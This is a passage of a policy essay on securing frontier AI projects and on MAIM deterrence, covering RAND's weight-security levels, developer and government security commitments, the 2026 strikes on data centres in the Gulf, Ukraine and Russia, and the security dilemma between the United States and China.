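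| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading spy agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading spy agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

They thought level five was out of reach at the time and that companies would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. The scale measures protection against theft, so a data centre at level five could still be destroyed by a drone strike.

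The security commitments that AI developers published in 2025 stopped short of the top level of RAND's scale. Google DeepMind, which adopted the scale, recommended roughly level four for models able to automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its Claude Opus 4 model, mainly to guard against criminals and other non-state attackers. DeepMind's recommendation would make a project hardest to penetrate at the stage when Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to see inside it.

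Governments have recommended stronger security than they require. Trump's AI Action Plan recommends high-security data centres that would come close to level five, but does not require them. ARI (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that existing federal rules do not suit some threats particular to AI. One is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Securing the weights does not prevent this. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres, but its duties are not yet in force.

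Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to be secure enough to stop terrorists and criminals, but not to try to be secure against superpowers. They argue that stronger security would take time and money from research, and that a rival might treat it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Critics can answer that the same paper recommends an American policy of staying ahead, and that a model China can steal is a poor basis for that policy. Hendrycks and colleagues accept some theft because it narrows the gap between the two countries, but a thief may not keep a stolen model safe from others.

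### What the strikes of 2026 can show

The attacks in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia support the premise that a determined state can disable large commercial data centres, even with cheap weapons. They are weaker evidence that it could halt an AI programme spread over a continent. Weeks later, outsiders could not tell whether Yandex's three supercomputers had survived. A government that bombed a rival's project would be similarly unsure of the damage and might feel obliged to strike again.

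None of the attackers was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Iran's list of 29 "tech targets" in March, which sorted buildings by owner, included sites belonging to seven American companies, among them six of IBM's and five each of Amazon's and Microsoft's, according to CSIS. Dennis Murphy of Georgia Tech points out that American forces made heavy use of AI in their attacks on Iran, so Iran had a reason to worry about computing that was already in use.

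Iran's threat in early April against the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi came closest to MAIM. According to the newsletter Memorandum, it was the first threat against a single named data centre. But Iran made it during a war and had no comparable project of its own. The UAE responded by considering whether to spread out the site and put parts of it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to discourage this kind of hardening, though one reaction to a wartime threat is weak evidence of how a superpower would behave.

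The strikes count against the hope that mutual vulnerability would protect data centres in wartime, since Russia and Ukraine could each hit the other's and both did. MAIM, however, is meant to prevent a bid for dominance in peacetime. A test of it would need a government that considered such a bid and held back for fear of sabotage, and the evidence of that would be in secret records.

### One side's protection, the other's threat

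As a securitising move, the proposal comes from private citizens. The referent object is the survival of any state that falls behind, and the threat is a rival's AI project. The audience is unusual because it includes leaders on both sides. American leaders have to accept that a Chinese project could endanger their country's survival, and Chinese leaders have to believe that the Americans accept this, whether or not they agree themselves. The proposed measure, sabotage in peacetime, is far outside normal politics. According to Mazarr, neither government had adopted the idea by early 2026, so the intended audience has not accepted the move. Its main effect so far has been on experts, several of whom responded by proposing ways to protect data centres.

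Biden and Trump described American AI data centres as necessary for national security. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, China may see those data centres as a threat to its existence, and the United States may see Chinese ones the same way. Zeng saw this security dilemma in the two countries' AI policies. It could leave both worse off even if neither wants a conflict.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when others cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI data centres meet both conditions. They are large and fragile, which makes them easier to attack than to defend, and one that trains a model for hospitals looks the same from above as one that trains a model for an air force. Guards, secrecy and buried cables don't reveal a project's purpose either, because they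 protect peaceful and hostile projects equally well.

Under MAIM, states would accept that attack is easy and try to make their intentions clearer through warnings, inspections and checks on where chips are. Mazarr would try to make attack harder and rely on promises and intelligence to keep each side informed. The two plans conflict over concealment, but both would benefit from verification, such as the timing test that shows roughly where a chip is. That test cannot show what the chip is computing, which is what a government frightened of a rival's project would want to know. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays, commissioned jointly with RAND, on whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before anyone has built artificial general intelligence. During that period, a government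 would have to judge a half-finished project by the project's chips and electricity use and whatever spies could find out.
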